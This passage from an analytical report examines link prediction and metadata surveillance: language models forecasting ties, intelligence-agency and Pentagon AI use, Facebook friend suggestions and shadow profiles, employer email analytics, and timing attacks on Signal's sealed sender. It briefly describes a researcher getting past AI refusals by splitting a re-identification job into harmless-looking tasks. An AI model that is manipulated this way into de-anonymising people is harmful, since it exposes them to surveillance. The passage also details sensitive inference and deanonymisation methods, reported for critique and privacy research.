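Specialised models have kept more of an advantage in link prediction. *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* (2025) compared language models with graph models, neural networks designed for network data. The smaller off-the-shelf language models did worse than most of the specialised ones, but they improved with size and when the prompt described more of the surrounding network. Language models did best of all after instruction tuning, further training on worked examples of the task. That training takes specialist skill, so the result doesn't show that anyone with a chatbot can match a dedicated model.

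A later comparison, *Bridging Semantics and Structure* (2026), makes it possible to see how much the text contributes. The nodes are scientific papers and the ties are citations. The researchers used e5-large, a language model that converts text into numbers, both alone and with a graph model that looks at shared neighbours. The figures are AUCs:

| Method | Cora | PubMed | Papers from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
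| Text only | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Text only, after further training | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Text and shared neighbours | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Two papers on the same subject often cite each other, so their text alone is a good predictor of a citation between them. Adding the citation network still improved predictions on all three datasets, most of all on Cora, where the text was least informative. With call records, the analyst has only the network, which language models handle less well than text.

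*Self-Exploring Language Models for Explainable Link Forecasting on Temporal Graphs* (2025) comes closer to the surveillance problem, because its model forecasts ties from a time-ordered history. The researchers turned each forecast into a written question, trained a small language model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and compared it with DyGFormer and two other temporal graph models. The small model's main practical advantage is that an analyst could apply it to a new network without training another model from scratch. Its reasoning was less consistent than that of larger models, and its explanations matched its answers less well, so an analyst could get a correct forecast with a misleading explanation.

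A language model can also write a program to make the forecast, for example by computing Adamic-Adar scores or counting recent messages. On the Enron emails, such simple rules achieved much of DyGFormer's performance. This is probably the most realistic way for a general-purpose model to replace a specialist. It makes known methods available to more people but doesn't make their forecasts more accurate.

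### Writing the assessment

The last step is to write down what the records mean, and the main danger is a confident mistake. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. In the Reddit experiment, Lermen and colleagues found that similarity between two profiles was a poor guide to whether a match was right. They got better results by having a model compare proposed matches two at a time and rank them all in a tournament. Overconfidence can therefore be partly corrected, but the researchers could set their thresholds for accepting a match because they knew the right answers. To do the same, an agency would need solved cases that resemble its unsolved ones.

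Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that some predictions can't be checked even in principle. If a model flags someone as a threat and no attack follows, the model may have been wrong, or something may have stopped the attack. This objection works well against forecasts of violence, but it applies less to link prediction, because the next month's records show whether two people were in touch.

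Patel, who works at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, also doubts that language models can meet the standards for US intelligence reports. Analysts must record the source of each claim and separate what they know from what they infer, but a model may answer the same question differently each time. She says a model can draw on a fixed set of documents and cite them, but that nobody has shown how well this works for intelligence. The problem is smaller for contact records, because a model can write a program that counts calls, and a colleague can run it again and get the same number. But the problem remains when the model explains why two people called each other.

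CETaS's *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* examined how to present AI-derived findings to senior decision-makers. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the study.

Staff may accept mistaken findings because of automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as correct, or because they expect more blame for ignoring a correct flag than for acting on a false one. Cheap searches add to the pressure to accept findings unchecked. If an agent produces 1,000 names at 90% precision for a few thousand dollars, about 100 of them will be wrong. At half an hour per name, checking the whole list would take one analyst 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. An office that bought the system to save on staff will be tempted to skip most of the checking.

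### What is known about agencies' use

In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, the campaign group Privacy International concludes that British intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of large quantities of public and private data, and that the tools can probably map relationships and identify targets. The group drew on leaked documents, procurement notices and official statements. It says it also relied partly on assumptions based on other countries' practice and on what AI tools can do.

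The firmest evidence of intelligence agencies using AI covers less sensitive tasks. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 said publicly that their agencies use AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information in large amounts of data. The British government has also given a national security investment fund £330 million over four years, which may pay for AI among other technologies. Neither is evidence that an agency has used a language model to predict who knows whom. Privacy International has a stronger basis for objecting that the agencies are exempt from many of the rules that would force them to disclose such use.

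Computing reported in *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws for AI* that GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 wanted looser safeguards on large personal datasets so that they could train AI models on them. In a British study of automated analysis for national security, only one in ten members of the public supported collecting data for predictive tools, according to Computer Weekly.

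The Pentagon announced in May 2026 that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would supply AI for its classified networks. Patel writes in Just Security that the military also buys commercial data about Americans, including location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. She is concerned that analysts could use the AI on this data, for example by asking a model who in a dataset is likely to join a protest. She documents the contracts and the data purchases, but no case of a Pentagon analyst asking such a question.

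Her second article, on foreign-intelligence data, also bases its argument on what models can do. Analysts who hope AI will find hidden connections might mark more messages as potentially useful, which would let the agency keep them longer. Reports replace an American's name with a label such as USP1, but a model might identify the person without the formal request an analyst would have to make. Rules on searching for Americans apply when an analyst types in a name or email address, but a model can find the same person from a description.

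The point about searches is the most convincing, because searching by meaning instead of by name is an ordinary function of these systems. The point about masked names is less certain. The re-identification experiments used forums and interviews full of personal detail, and Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. A short intelligence report may be more like those decisions than like years of Reddit comments.

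In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models for mass surveillance, given the limits in US law. In the same article, Guariglia, who studies police surveillance, urged people to watch what infrastructure the government is putting in place, because the uses for it tend to come later.

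### What AI developers forbid

Anthropic's Pentagon contract prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. In March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

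The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that the restriction on Claude was unnecessary because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. But the government doesn't count buying data from brokers as surveillance, so the Pentagon and Anthropic could both oppose mass surveillance and still disagree about what Claude may do. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cites a New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted permission to collect and analyse commercial data on Americans in bulk, such as locations and web browsing. Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* reports that US agencies increasingly use AI to analyse such purchased data.

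Anthropic's own limit also had gaps. The company told the Pentagon that the NSA could use its models on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, according to press reports quoted in *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead*, by the campaign group Restore the Fourth. The group objects that this material includes Americans' communications.

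OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. After criticism, it added a ban on domestic surveillance of "US persons", a legal term mainly covering citizens and permanent residents. The ban also covers purchased location and browsing data, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Robotics Chief Quits Over Pentagon Deal*. On paper, this answers the main objection to the "any lawful use" formula. But the agreement doesn't cover the NSA, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, so the ban wouldn't necessarily apply if the NSA used the models under another contract.

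The courts have disagreed about whether the government may punish a company for insisting on such terms. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon's action was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the government's fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, and in late November Morse thought the court probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

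Even a company that keeps its terms would find them hard to enforce. It probably sees little of what happens on a classified network, and the Pentagon objects to models that refuse requests. Refusals are also unreliable. Before Lermen and colleagues ran their experiments, another researcher had identified six scientists from the Anthropic interviews by splitting the job into tasks that looked harmless. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can detect this kind of misuse, because ordinary customers also summarise profiles, search lists and rank results.

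## Company uses: friend suggestions and forecasts of staff departures

The most familiar use of link prediction is the list of suggested friends on a social media site, such as Facebook's People You May Know. Employers apply related methods to staff email to map who works with whom and to try to predict who will resign. Social networks and employers hold far more complete records than most investigators do, and many of the people in those records never agreed to the analysis.

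### How Facebook suggests friends

Facebook suggests friends in three steps, according to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, last updated in December 2024. The system first gathers candidates, such as friends of friends and members of the same groups. It then scores and ranks them, highest first. Finally, it removes profiles that may break Facebook's rules.

The score combines several predictions, mainly whether the user will send a friend request and whether the other person will accept it. Facebook makes these predictions separately for people in the United States, for frequent users and for occasional users with fewer than 60 friends. Many of the signals measure the other person's activity, such as how many requests they have left unanswered, how often they accept requests, and when they last used the site.

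Two other signals are closer to the methods that researchers use on email and phone records. The first is the number of mutual friends divided by the two people's total number of friends, which resembles a standard score called the Jaccard coefficient:

$$J(x,y) = \frac{|\Gamma(x) \cap \Gamma(y)|}{|\Gamma(x) \cup \Gamma(y)|}$$

Suppose Ann has 100 friends and shares ten of them with Ben, who has 50. Together they have 140 different friends, so their score is 10/140, or about 0.07. If Ann also shares ten friends with Carla, who has 2,000, their score is about 0.005. Sharing ten friends with Carla is weaker evidence of a connection, because anyone with 2,000 friends will share a few with almost everybody nearby.

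The second is whether the suggested person has uploaded the user's contact details. If Ben lets Facebook read his phone's address book and Ann's number is in it, Facebook has a reason to suggest Ben to Ann, even if she has never shared her own contacts.

Meta lists only some of the signals behind its friend suggestions, and warns that they change often. Location isn't on the list, but Facebook may still use it. Users can hide the suggestions or dismiss them one at a time. They can also limit friend requests to friends of friends, and then only that group sees them as a suggestion. None of the controls that Meta describes removes a person from everybody else's suggestions.

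### Suggestions that exposed private ties

The journalist Kashmir Hill reported that Facebook had suggested a psychiatrist's patients to one another as friends (*Facebook recommended that this psychiatrist's patients friend each other*, Splinter, 2016). According to Fortune (2016), the patients included people with serious illnesses or suicidal tendencies.

Lisa was sure that Facebook had used location data, because her patients all visited the same office. Hill suspected it had used Lisa's phone number. Sophos News (2016) reports that Lisa found she had given Facebook her mobile number at some point, and her patients could also have had it in their phones. Two patients who had her number and let Facebook read their contacts would then share Lisa as a contact, even if they had never met.

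A score that favours little-known shared contacts, as Adamic-Adar does, would make this problem worse. If 30 patients have Lisa's number, she adds 1/ln 30, about 0.29, to the score of each pair of patients. A pizza shop whose number is in 3,000 phones adds only 0.12. The score treats a psychiatrist's patients much like the members of a small club. Facebook has not said that it uses this formula, but any method that favours small groups would have the same problem.

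Facebook neither confirmed nor denied that the phone number was the cause. It told Fortune that it could not explain a recommendation without more information from the people involved. Patient confidentiality prevented both Hill and Facebook from investigating, so the phone number is an unconfirmed explanation, though the most likely one.

A year later, Hill wrote about a suggestion she had received herself, and Slashdot's *Facebook Figured Out My Family Secrets, And It Won't Tell Me How* quotes her account. Facebook had suggested an older woman in Ohio with whom she had no friends in common. The woman turned out to be a relative through Hill's biological grandfather, whom Hill had never met and who had abandoned her father when he was a baby. According to the headline, Facebook would not tell her how it made the connection.

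A single case like this could be chance, though that isn't a very good explanation. If a user sees 5,000 random strangers and has 50 unknown relatives among 200 million accounts, the probability of seeing at least one relative is about 1 in 800. Across 200 million users, that would still be 250,000 people, and only someone who noticed such a suggestion would write about it. But suggestions aren't random, and a family member's address book would easily explain this one.

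Lisa's patients were harmed by a correct inference. They did have something in common, and a more accurate system would have exposed them more often. In most uses of link prediction, the harm comes from errors, such as the police mistaking a stranger for an associate. Facebook also trains its system on whether people send and accept requests, so the system can't distinguish a suggestion that alarms someone from one that bores them.

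Facebook had been storing email addresses and phone numbers from other people's contact lists and attaching them to users' accounts, according to *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014). A fault in 2013 exposed this practice. It revealed private information about six million users, according to Garcia's lecture slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*. Facebook officials replied that collecting the data did not breach privacy because members had submitted it voluntarily. That was true of the members who uploaded their address books, but not of the people listed in them. By 2014, the terms of Facebook's mobile app also let it collect metadata on how often a user called or emailed particular contacts.

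### Predicting ties between people who never joined

Address books also list people without accounts. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) asked in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* whether a social network could work out which non-members know each other.

Nobody has a full record of who knows whom outside Facebook, so the researchers treated the Facebook network of students at each of five US universities as a complete society. They labeled some students members and the rest non-members, and assumed that a certain share of the members had uploaded their address books. They gave the program only the ties between members and the uploaders' ties to non-members, and used it to predict the ties between non-members.

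The way people join might affect the result, so the researchers simulated five ways. These ranged from everybody deciding independently to one person joining, then all of that person's friends, then all of their friends.

The program considered only pairs of non-members with at least one member friend in common. For each pair, it calculated features such as the number of shared contacts, the number of three-step routes between them, and how well their member friends knew one another. The researchers trained a random forest on data from four universities to predict friendships from these features, then tested it on a fifth university. A company could make the same kind of predictions by training on its own members.

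*You are who knows you*, a short companion paper by Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, reports an AUC above 0.85 at four of the five universities when at least half of the students were members and at least 40% of the members had uploaded their contacts. The exception was Caltech, by far the smallest and densest network. The result held for every way of joining except the one that spread outwards from a single person.

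The researchers also checked the top of the program's ranked list. For a group of non-members with 1,000 ties, for example, they counted how many of the first 1,000 guesses were right. At three universities, at least 40% were right for three of the five ways of joining. At most of the universities, there were between 0.0002 and 0.03 ties for every pair without one, so random guesses would have been right no more than 3% of the time. A list that is 40% right is useful to an advertiser or an investigator. This test is also harder and more realistic than restoring ties deleted from a single network.

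The main weakness is that all the "non-members" were really on Facebook. Real non-members may have fewer friends, or friends who also stay off Facebook, and the method can't detect them unless a member lists them. Horvát and colleagues cite two surveys of students that found no differences in social trust or life satisfaction between users and non-users, but neither measured how sociable the students were. The researchers also used Facebook friendships to stand in for email contacts, and each test took place within one campus, where people who share a friend are unusually likely to have met.

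### Shadow profiles

A company could also infer facts about a non-member from the friends who did join. Critics call a file of such inferences a shadow profile. Sarigol and colleagues tested the idea on 3.4 million profiles and about 11 million friendships from Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. The Internet Archive had saved Friendster's public pages.

Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so the researchers could go back to any point in the site's growth and treat everybody who joined later as a non-user. Horvát and colleagues had to invent a model of how people join. The Friendster researchers assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of the users at that point had shared their contact lists. They trained a random forest on how users' sexual orientation related to that of their friends and friends' friends, then used it to predict, from contacts alone, the orientation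 of people who had not yet joined.

When 60% of the users had joined and 90% of them shared contacts, the program correctly classified 52% of the non-users who had at least one friend on the site, using six categories that combined gender and orientation. Heterosexual men made up 47% of the people in a related test. If the non-users were similar, a program that put everyone in that category would have been right almost as often.

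The program identified gay men more often when more of their friends on the site were gay. Few had many gay friends there, and the program identified only 9% of men with one gay friend in ten. The rate rose clearly once gay men made up a fifth to a half of a man's friends. The risk is therefore greatest for members of a minority who mostly know one another, and they may also have the most to lose from exposure.

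Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, returned to the Friendster data with relationship status as well as orientation. He found that predictions about non-users improved as the site grew and as more users shared their contacts, and that the two effects multiplied. Simple arithmetic shows why. If a non-user has n friends, a share t of them have joined and a share ρ of those have uploaded their contacts, the site can see this many of the friendships:

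$$n_{seen} = n \cdot t \cdot \rho$$

With 100 friends and both shares at 50%, the site detects 25 of them. If only t rises to 90%, it detects 45, and if both shares rise to 90%, it detects 81.

Data about people's friends can also reveal other traits. In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues studied a random sample of 1,017 Twitter users and the 68,447 people they exchanged replies with. They predicted the home locations of people who had not yet joined Twitter from the locations of friends who already used the mobile app, and did far better than chance. Location is easier to predict than sexual orientation because most people have friends nearby.

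None of this is evidence that companies build such profiles. Sarigol and colleagues say they have no proof of it, and Garcia said the same in Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*. He concluded, "You are not in full control of your privacy." The experiments support that claim well, because friends' choices alone exposed information about the people in them.

### Picking out a partner by dispersion

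The pattern of a Facebook user's friendships can show who matters most to them. In the phone study at Stanford, the volunteers' partners were usually the people they called most. Backstrom, who worked at Facebook, and Kleinberg tried to identify a user's partner without any record of contact, using only the user's list of friends and the ties among them (*Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, 2013).

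Picking the friend who has the most mutual friends with a user often identifies a colleague or an old classmate instead of the user's partner, because people in an office or a class tend to know each other. A partner may share fewer friends with the user, but those friends come from separate parts of the user's life, such as work, family and school.

Backstrom and Kleinberg called this property dispersion. For a user u and a friend v, let C be the set of their mutual friends. Dispersion counts the pairs of people in C who are strangers to each other:

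$$disp(u,v) = \sum_{s,t \in C} d(s,t)$$

Here d is 1 if s and t are not friends and have no mutual friends in u's network besides u and v, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Ann and Ben share four friends: two of Ann's colleagues (who know each other), her sister and her former flatmate. Five of the six pairs among these friends are strangers, so Ben's dispersion is 5. Ann's colleague Carla shares ten friends with her, all from the same office, and has a dispersion of 0. Carla therefore ranks above Ben by number of mutual friends but below him by dispersion.

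Dividing dispersion by the number of mutual friends improves the method. The best version repeats the calculation and gives more weight to mutual friends who score highly.

The researchers tested these measures on about 1.3 million randomly chosen users who were at least 20 years old, had between 50 and 2,000 friends and had named a partner on their profile. They hid the partner's identity and checked whether the top-ranked friend was the right person:

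| Users' status | Most mutual friends | Dispersion | Most photos together | Most profile views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.7% | 50.6% | 41.5% | 30.1% |
| Married | 32.1% | 60.7% | 44.9% | 21.0% |
| Engaged | 17.9% | 44.6% | 44.2% | 39.1% |
| In a relationship | 13.2% | 34.4% | 34.7% | 44.1% |

A random guess would be right at most 2% of the time, and about 0.5% of the time for a user with the median 205 friends. Dispersion works best for married couples because partners need time to introduce each other to their friends. For new relationships, counting how often the user views each friend's profile is more accurate. A program that combined 120 measures of friendship structure and activity found the partner 70.5% of the time.

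When the friend ranked highest by dispersion was not the user's partner, that friend was often a relative. For married users, the top-ranked friend was the spouse or a family member more than 75% of the time.

All these users had a partner. Predicting whether someone has a partner is much harder. In a sample where 59.8% of people had one, always answering "partner" would be right 59.8% of the time. Using the friendship network raised accuracy only to 61.6%, while using age, gender, country and time on the site gave 67.9%. Friendship structure can therefore suggest who someone's partner is if they have one, but it is weak evidence that they have one.

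Dispersion is also related to whether couples stay together. Backstrom and Kleinberg followed about 400,000 users who were "in a relationship" and checked which had changed to "single" 60 days later. In relationships up to a year old, the change was roughly 50% more likely if dispersion had failed to identify the partner. They compared relationships of similar age and users of similar age, so the higher breakup rate among new couples doesn't by itself explain the result.

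This is still a weak forecast for any one couple. If 6% of the couples whom dispersion recognised split up within 60 days, 9% of the others would, leaving 91% still together. The data also can't show whether separate circles of friends strain a relationship or whether less committed couples don't bother to mix their friends.

### Forecasting who will resign

Email records show an employer which staff actually write to each other, in addition to the formal working relationships it already knows about. Gloor, Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting managerial turnover through e-mail based social network analysis*, studied 18 months of email among 866 managers at a large global service company, 111 of whom resigned during that time.

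One of their measures was closeness, which is high for people who can reach everyone else in few steps. With n people in the network and d the number of steps between two of them, it is:

$$C(x) = \frac{n-1}{\sum_{y \neq x} d(x,y)}$$

In a group of four, a manager who writes to all the others has a closeness of 3/3, or 1. Someone at the end of a chain of four is one, two and three steps from the others, which gives 3/6, or 0.5. Another measure, betweenness, is high for people who lie on the shortest routes between others.

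Managers who left had lower closeness on average than those who stayed, and their conversations were less engaged. From about five months before leaving, they became somewhat better connected, their betweenness fluctuated more, and they had to send more messages before they got a reply. The researchers concentrated on the fifth and fourth months before departure, when few managers would have started handing over their work, so these changes are probably not just a result of giving notice.

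The researchers also measured how emotional and how complex the managers' language was, so part of the evidence was not metadata. The delay in getting replies depends on colleagues as much as on the manager, so a person's forecast can change because other people have become busy.

These differences between averages don't show how many leavers an employer could identify in advance. Predicting that everyone will stay would be right for 87% of the managers. Suppose a good model catches 80% of leavers and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. About 12 of the 866 managers left in an average two-month period. The model would flag ten of them, along with about 170 managers who were staying, so about one flag in 18 would be right. Over the full 18 months, 37% of flags would be right, but a warning that covers 18 months is less useful.

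As with party switching in the Italian parliament, most flags would be wrong, and acting on them can change the outcome. A manager who loses a promotion because a program flagged them as likely to resign may then resign, which makes the forecast look correct. If the company instead offers a pay rise and the manager stays, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the rise worked. An employer could check the method only by leaving some of the flagged people alone and comparing them with the others.

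### Communication analytics for employers

Most commercial products show how staff communicate and leave the forecasting to the customer. In November 2020 Wolfie Christl, an Austrian privacy researcher, drew attention to Productivity Score, a feature of Microsoft's office software that let employers see how much named employees used email, chat and shared documents over 28 days. Critics described it as workplace surveillance.

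Microsoft responded on 1 December, when Jared Spataro, the vice president responsible for the software, announced that it would remove user names from the product and show data on communication, meetings and teamwork only for the organisation as a whole. The company later renamed the product Adoption Score. The change met the main objection to the product, but customers still had their own email logs.

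Viva Insights, which Microsoft launched in 2021, analyses similar data. It can report the size of people's networks, meaning the number of colleagues with whom they had at least two meaningful exchanges in four weeks. It hides results for groups below a minimum size, but this protects individuals only partly. Suppose a team of 11 people has an average network of 30 colleagues, and after one person transfers, the other ten average 28. The total has fallen from 330 to 280, so if nothing else changed, the person who left had a network of 50.

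Employers can also buy tools that look for staff who may steal data. In 2025, Microsoft's Purview included a template for departing employees that began scoring a person's activity once the personnel system recorded their resignation. This avoids most of the base-rate problem, because the employer starts from a small group known to be leaving. Starting from a resignation forecast instead would put the 170 loyal managers in the example above under the same scrutiny as the ten who were leaving.

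### Benefits and consent

Friend suggestions help people find old friends, and a user can dismiss a bad suggestion with one click. But the person who benefits is often not the person harmed. A psychiatrist's patient who uploads an address book may gain a few useful suggestions, while another patient's visits to the same psychiatrist are no longer private.

*Detrimental network effects in privacy* models how one person's consent can expose other people's data. It examines the case of Cambridge Analytica, a British company that obtained data about tens of millions of people through a Facebook app. The app collected details of its users' direct friends, but not of friends of friends. The model predicts that 270,000 installations gave access to 68 million US profiles, about 250 for each person who agreed. This is close to the 70.6 million that Facebook later reported.

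Employees are in a different position. They know that their employer runs the email system, but few can refuse to use it, so their agreement means little even when it is in a contract. The claimed benefit of forecasting departures is also harder to establish. Gloor and colleagues showed that leavers behave differently, but not that any company kept more staff by acting on this. A company that wants to know why managers leave could analyse past leavers' records without names, which would keep most of the benefit without producing a list of employees suspected of planning to leave.

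An email log also contains messages to and from customers, suppliers, job applicants and family members. These people have no contract with the employer and usually don't know that it analyses the traffic. Whether the company needs their agreement, or any justification at all, depends largely on the data protection law of the country where it operates.

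## Signal and WhatsApp: attempts to hide who talks to whom

Messaging apps now carry much of the contact that once left a trace on a phone bill or an email server. WhatsApp, owned by Meta, and Signal, run by a non-profit foundation, both use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. To deliver it, though, the operator normally has to know who sent it, to whom and when. Signal has tried to avoid learning this, while WhatsApp has done much less to avoid it. Researchers have found leaks in both.

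### What the companies hand over

Signal's answers to legal orders are better evidence of what it stores than its advertising is. A US order in November 2020 covered several kinds of records. Signal's lawyers replied in *Response to Order Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2703(d) & 3512* (2021) that it held only the time an account was created and the date it last connected. Signal's *Government Requests*, a list of the demands it has made public, describes the same answer to a 2016 subpoena. The latest entry, from 3 November 2026, concerns a grand jury subpoena from Washington.

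Investigators now seem to know what Signal can provide. In March, Signal (2026) published a subpoena for 37 phone numbers that asked only for those two details. Signal had no account for seven of the numbers and no data from the relevant period for another 24. It supplied dates for the other six.

WhatsApp can provide much more, according to an FBI document described in Rolling Stone's *FBI Document Says the Feds Can Get Your WhatsApp Data*. A subpoena gets basic subscriber details. With a search warrant, the FBI also gets the target's address book and a list of the WhatsApp users who have the target in theirs. Android Authority reports that under a pen register, an order to record contacts from then on, WhatsApp sends data every 15 minutes showing the source and destination of each message, but not its content.

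US agencies can get a pen register order without showing probable cause. IAPP's *DEA targets unknown Chinese WhatsApp users with pen registers* (2022) describes one that made WhatsApp monitor whom seven users in China and Macau communicated with. The orders can reach people abroad because WhatsApp is an American company, and its messages pass through US servers, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2018) noted.

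A pen register therefore produces the same kind of list as a phone bill, and the methods that work on call records should work on it too. The address books add ties between people who have not messaged each other. A target who never uploaded any contacts still appears in other people's address books, like the non-members in the Facebook experiments.

Signal's replies show what it had stored, which is less than it could observe. Its servers handle every message, so a government could order the company to start recording metadata, or an intruder could do so secretly. Signal designed its main metadata protection with these risks in mind.

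### Sealed sender

Signal introduced sealed sender in October 2018. In *Technology preview*, a post on Signal's blog, jlund (2018) compared it to posting a letter without a return address. Normally an app logs in before it sends a message, which tells the company who is sending it and lets it block spammers and impostors. Sealed sender replaces the login:

1. Ann's phone regularly collects a short-lived certificate from Signal, which confirms her phone number and her public key.
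2. When she writes to Ben, the phone encrypts the message, then encrypts it again together with the certificate, so that only Ben can see who sent it.
3. The phone passes the package to Signal without logging in. It also presents a delivery token, which Ann can compute only if Ben has shared his profile with her. Strangers can't, which limits spam.

Signal still sees that a message is for Ben and when it arrived. It can also see the internet address the message came from, and jlund acknowledged that internet addresses and timing still had to be dealt with.

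Martiny, Kaptchuk and colleagues showed in *Improving Signal's Sealed Sender* (2021) that timing alone can reveal who is writing to whom. When Ann messages Ben, his phone automatically returns a delivery receipt, typically within a second and a half. Signal can't see who wrote to Ben, but it can see who received something a moment later. One receipt proves little, because hundreds of other people receive a message in the same second. But Ann will be among the recipients every time she writes to Ben, while others will keep appearing only by chance or because they also write to him. Comparing these moments with randomly chosen ones rules out people who appear often because they receive a lot of messages.

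The researchers simulated a million users who together received 800 messages a second. If the messages went to random people, about 800 strangers would look like possible senders after Ann's first message to Ben, and fewer than one on average after her second. The simulation also included continuing conversations, and with these the method identified Ann within five messages. When six people were writing to Ben, it needed about 30 messages to him.

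They also proved a guarantee. Let t be the chance that Ann receives something just after Ben does, r the chance that she receives something at a random moment, m the number of users and n the number of moments of each kind that Signal observes. The probability that Ann ranks above everyone who is not in touch with Ben is at least:

$$1 - \frac{m}{c^{\,n}}, \qquad c = e^{(t-r)^2/4}$$

If t is 1 and r is close to 0, c is about 1.28, and 68 moments are enough for 95% certainty among a million users. Among ten million, it takes 77, so a larger crowd gives Ann very little extra protection. She would be better protected if Ben had many other correspondents, because t would then be smaller.

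The researchers had no access to Signal's traffic and offered their simulations only as order-of-magnitude estimates. They also doubted that Signal or anyone else was using the method, which requires control of Signal's servers. Even so, the argument depends on so few assumptions that the general result is hard to dispute. *No safety in numbers* (2023) extends the result from pairs to group chats.

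### Repairing sealed sender

Delaying receipts and sending dummy messages both work badly. Martiny and colleagues found that if phones delayed their receipts by up to an hour, Signal could still identify Ann after 60 messages in a population of 500,000. When dummy messages increased traffic to ten times its usual level, fewer than 1,000 possible senders remained after 100 messages. Letting people turn off receipts in both directions would help more, but ordinary replies would eventually reveal who was talking to whom.

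The researchers proposed anonymous mailboxes instead. Ann opens a mailbox without identifying herself and tells Ben its address in her first message. His replies and receipts then go to the mailbox, and Signal can't tell whose it is. If Ben opens one too, Signal can identify him only when the first message arrives.

To stop anyone from opening millions of mailboxes, Signal would give each user a daily allowance of permits. It would issue them using a blind signature, a way of signing something without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope through carbon paper. Signal could later check that a permit was valid but could not tell who had received it. Martiny and colleagues estimated that the computing for 10 million new mailboxes a day would cost less than $40 a month, not counting programmers' time. The scheme works only if users also hide their internet addresses, for example with the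 anonymity network Tor.

Signal acknowledged the findings before they were published, but there is no public sign that it has adopted the mailboxes. It still uses sealed sender, whereas WhatsApp's web version had no equivalent when *From Specs to Apps* (2026) compared the two in September. Signal also now lets people hide their phone number from search and give out a username.

Complexity is a more plausible main obstacle than cost, which is only $40 a month. Each addition to the app can introduce new faults, and Martiny and colleagues themselves listed complexity as a drawback. *Message Injection Attacks Against Signal* (Truong, Terzo and Paterson, 2026) describes two practical attacks that arise from poorly documented features of the app.

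### What strangers could learn

Someone who doesn't control the servers can also collect metadata. WhatsApp lets an app check phone numbers so that new users can see which of their contacts have accounts. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) reported that WhatsApp did not effectively limit the number of checks. They tested more than 100 million numbers an hour from a single university server and found 3.5 billion accounts, including some in China, Myanmar and North Korea, where WhatsApp is banned.

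About 57% of the accounts had a profile picture that anyone could see, and 29% had a public line of text. This information makes it easier to identify the person behind a phone number, which the Stanford researchers had needed directories and Google to do, but it doesn't reveal who talks to whom. It can also stay useful for years, since about half of the numbers in a leak of Facebook data collected six years earlier were still active on WhatsApp.

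Meta was slow to respond. The researchers first reported the lack of limits in September 2024, and in April 2025 Meta closed a report on the scale of the problem as "not applicable". Meta contacted them on 30 August, days before they planned to publish. By early October it had limited how many different accounts a user can look up over time and how many public pictures and texts they can view. The researchers tested these limits and found that they worked. WhatsApp said that the study had compiled "basic public information" and that messages had stayed private. The messages did stay private, but people who use WhatsApp where it is banned haven't chosen to make their use public.

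The other Vienna study, *Careless Whisper* (Gegenhuber, Günther and colleagues, 2024), examined the delivery receipts that also weaken sealed sender. It showed that a stranger who knows only a phone number could make WhatsApp or Signal return receipts without the owner noticing. The speed at which receipts return depends on what the phone is doing. The researchers could tell whether the phone's screen was on, how many devices the person used and, often, which operating systems those devices ran.

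In one test, researchers tracked a consenting colleague's trip to work. The receipts showed the home computer going offline, the phone leaving the home Wi-Fi, a call on the way, and the phone and a laptop connecting at the office.

The study didn't test whether receipts reveal relationships. Someone who monitored two people might notice that their phones were often active at the same time, but most people use their phones in the evening. This would be far weaker evidence of a relationship than Signal's own servers could provide. Monitoring through receipts is a greater danger to someone whom a former partner or an employer wants to watch.

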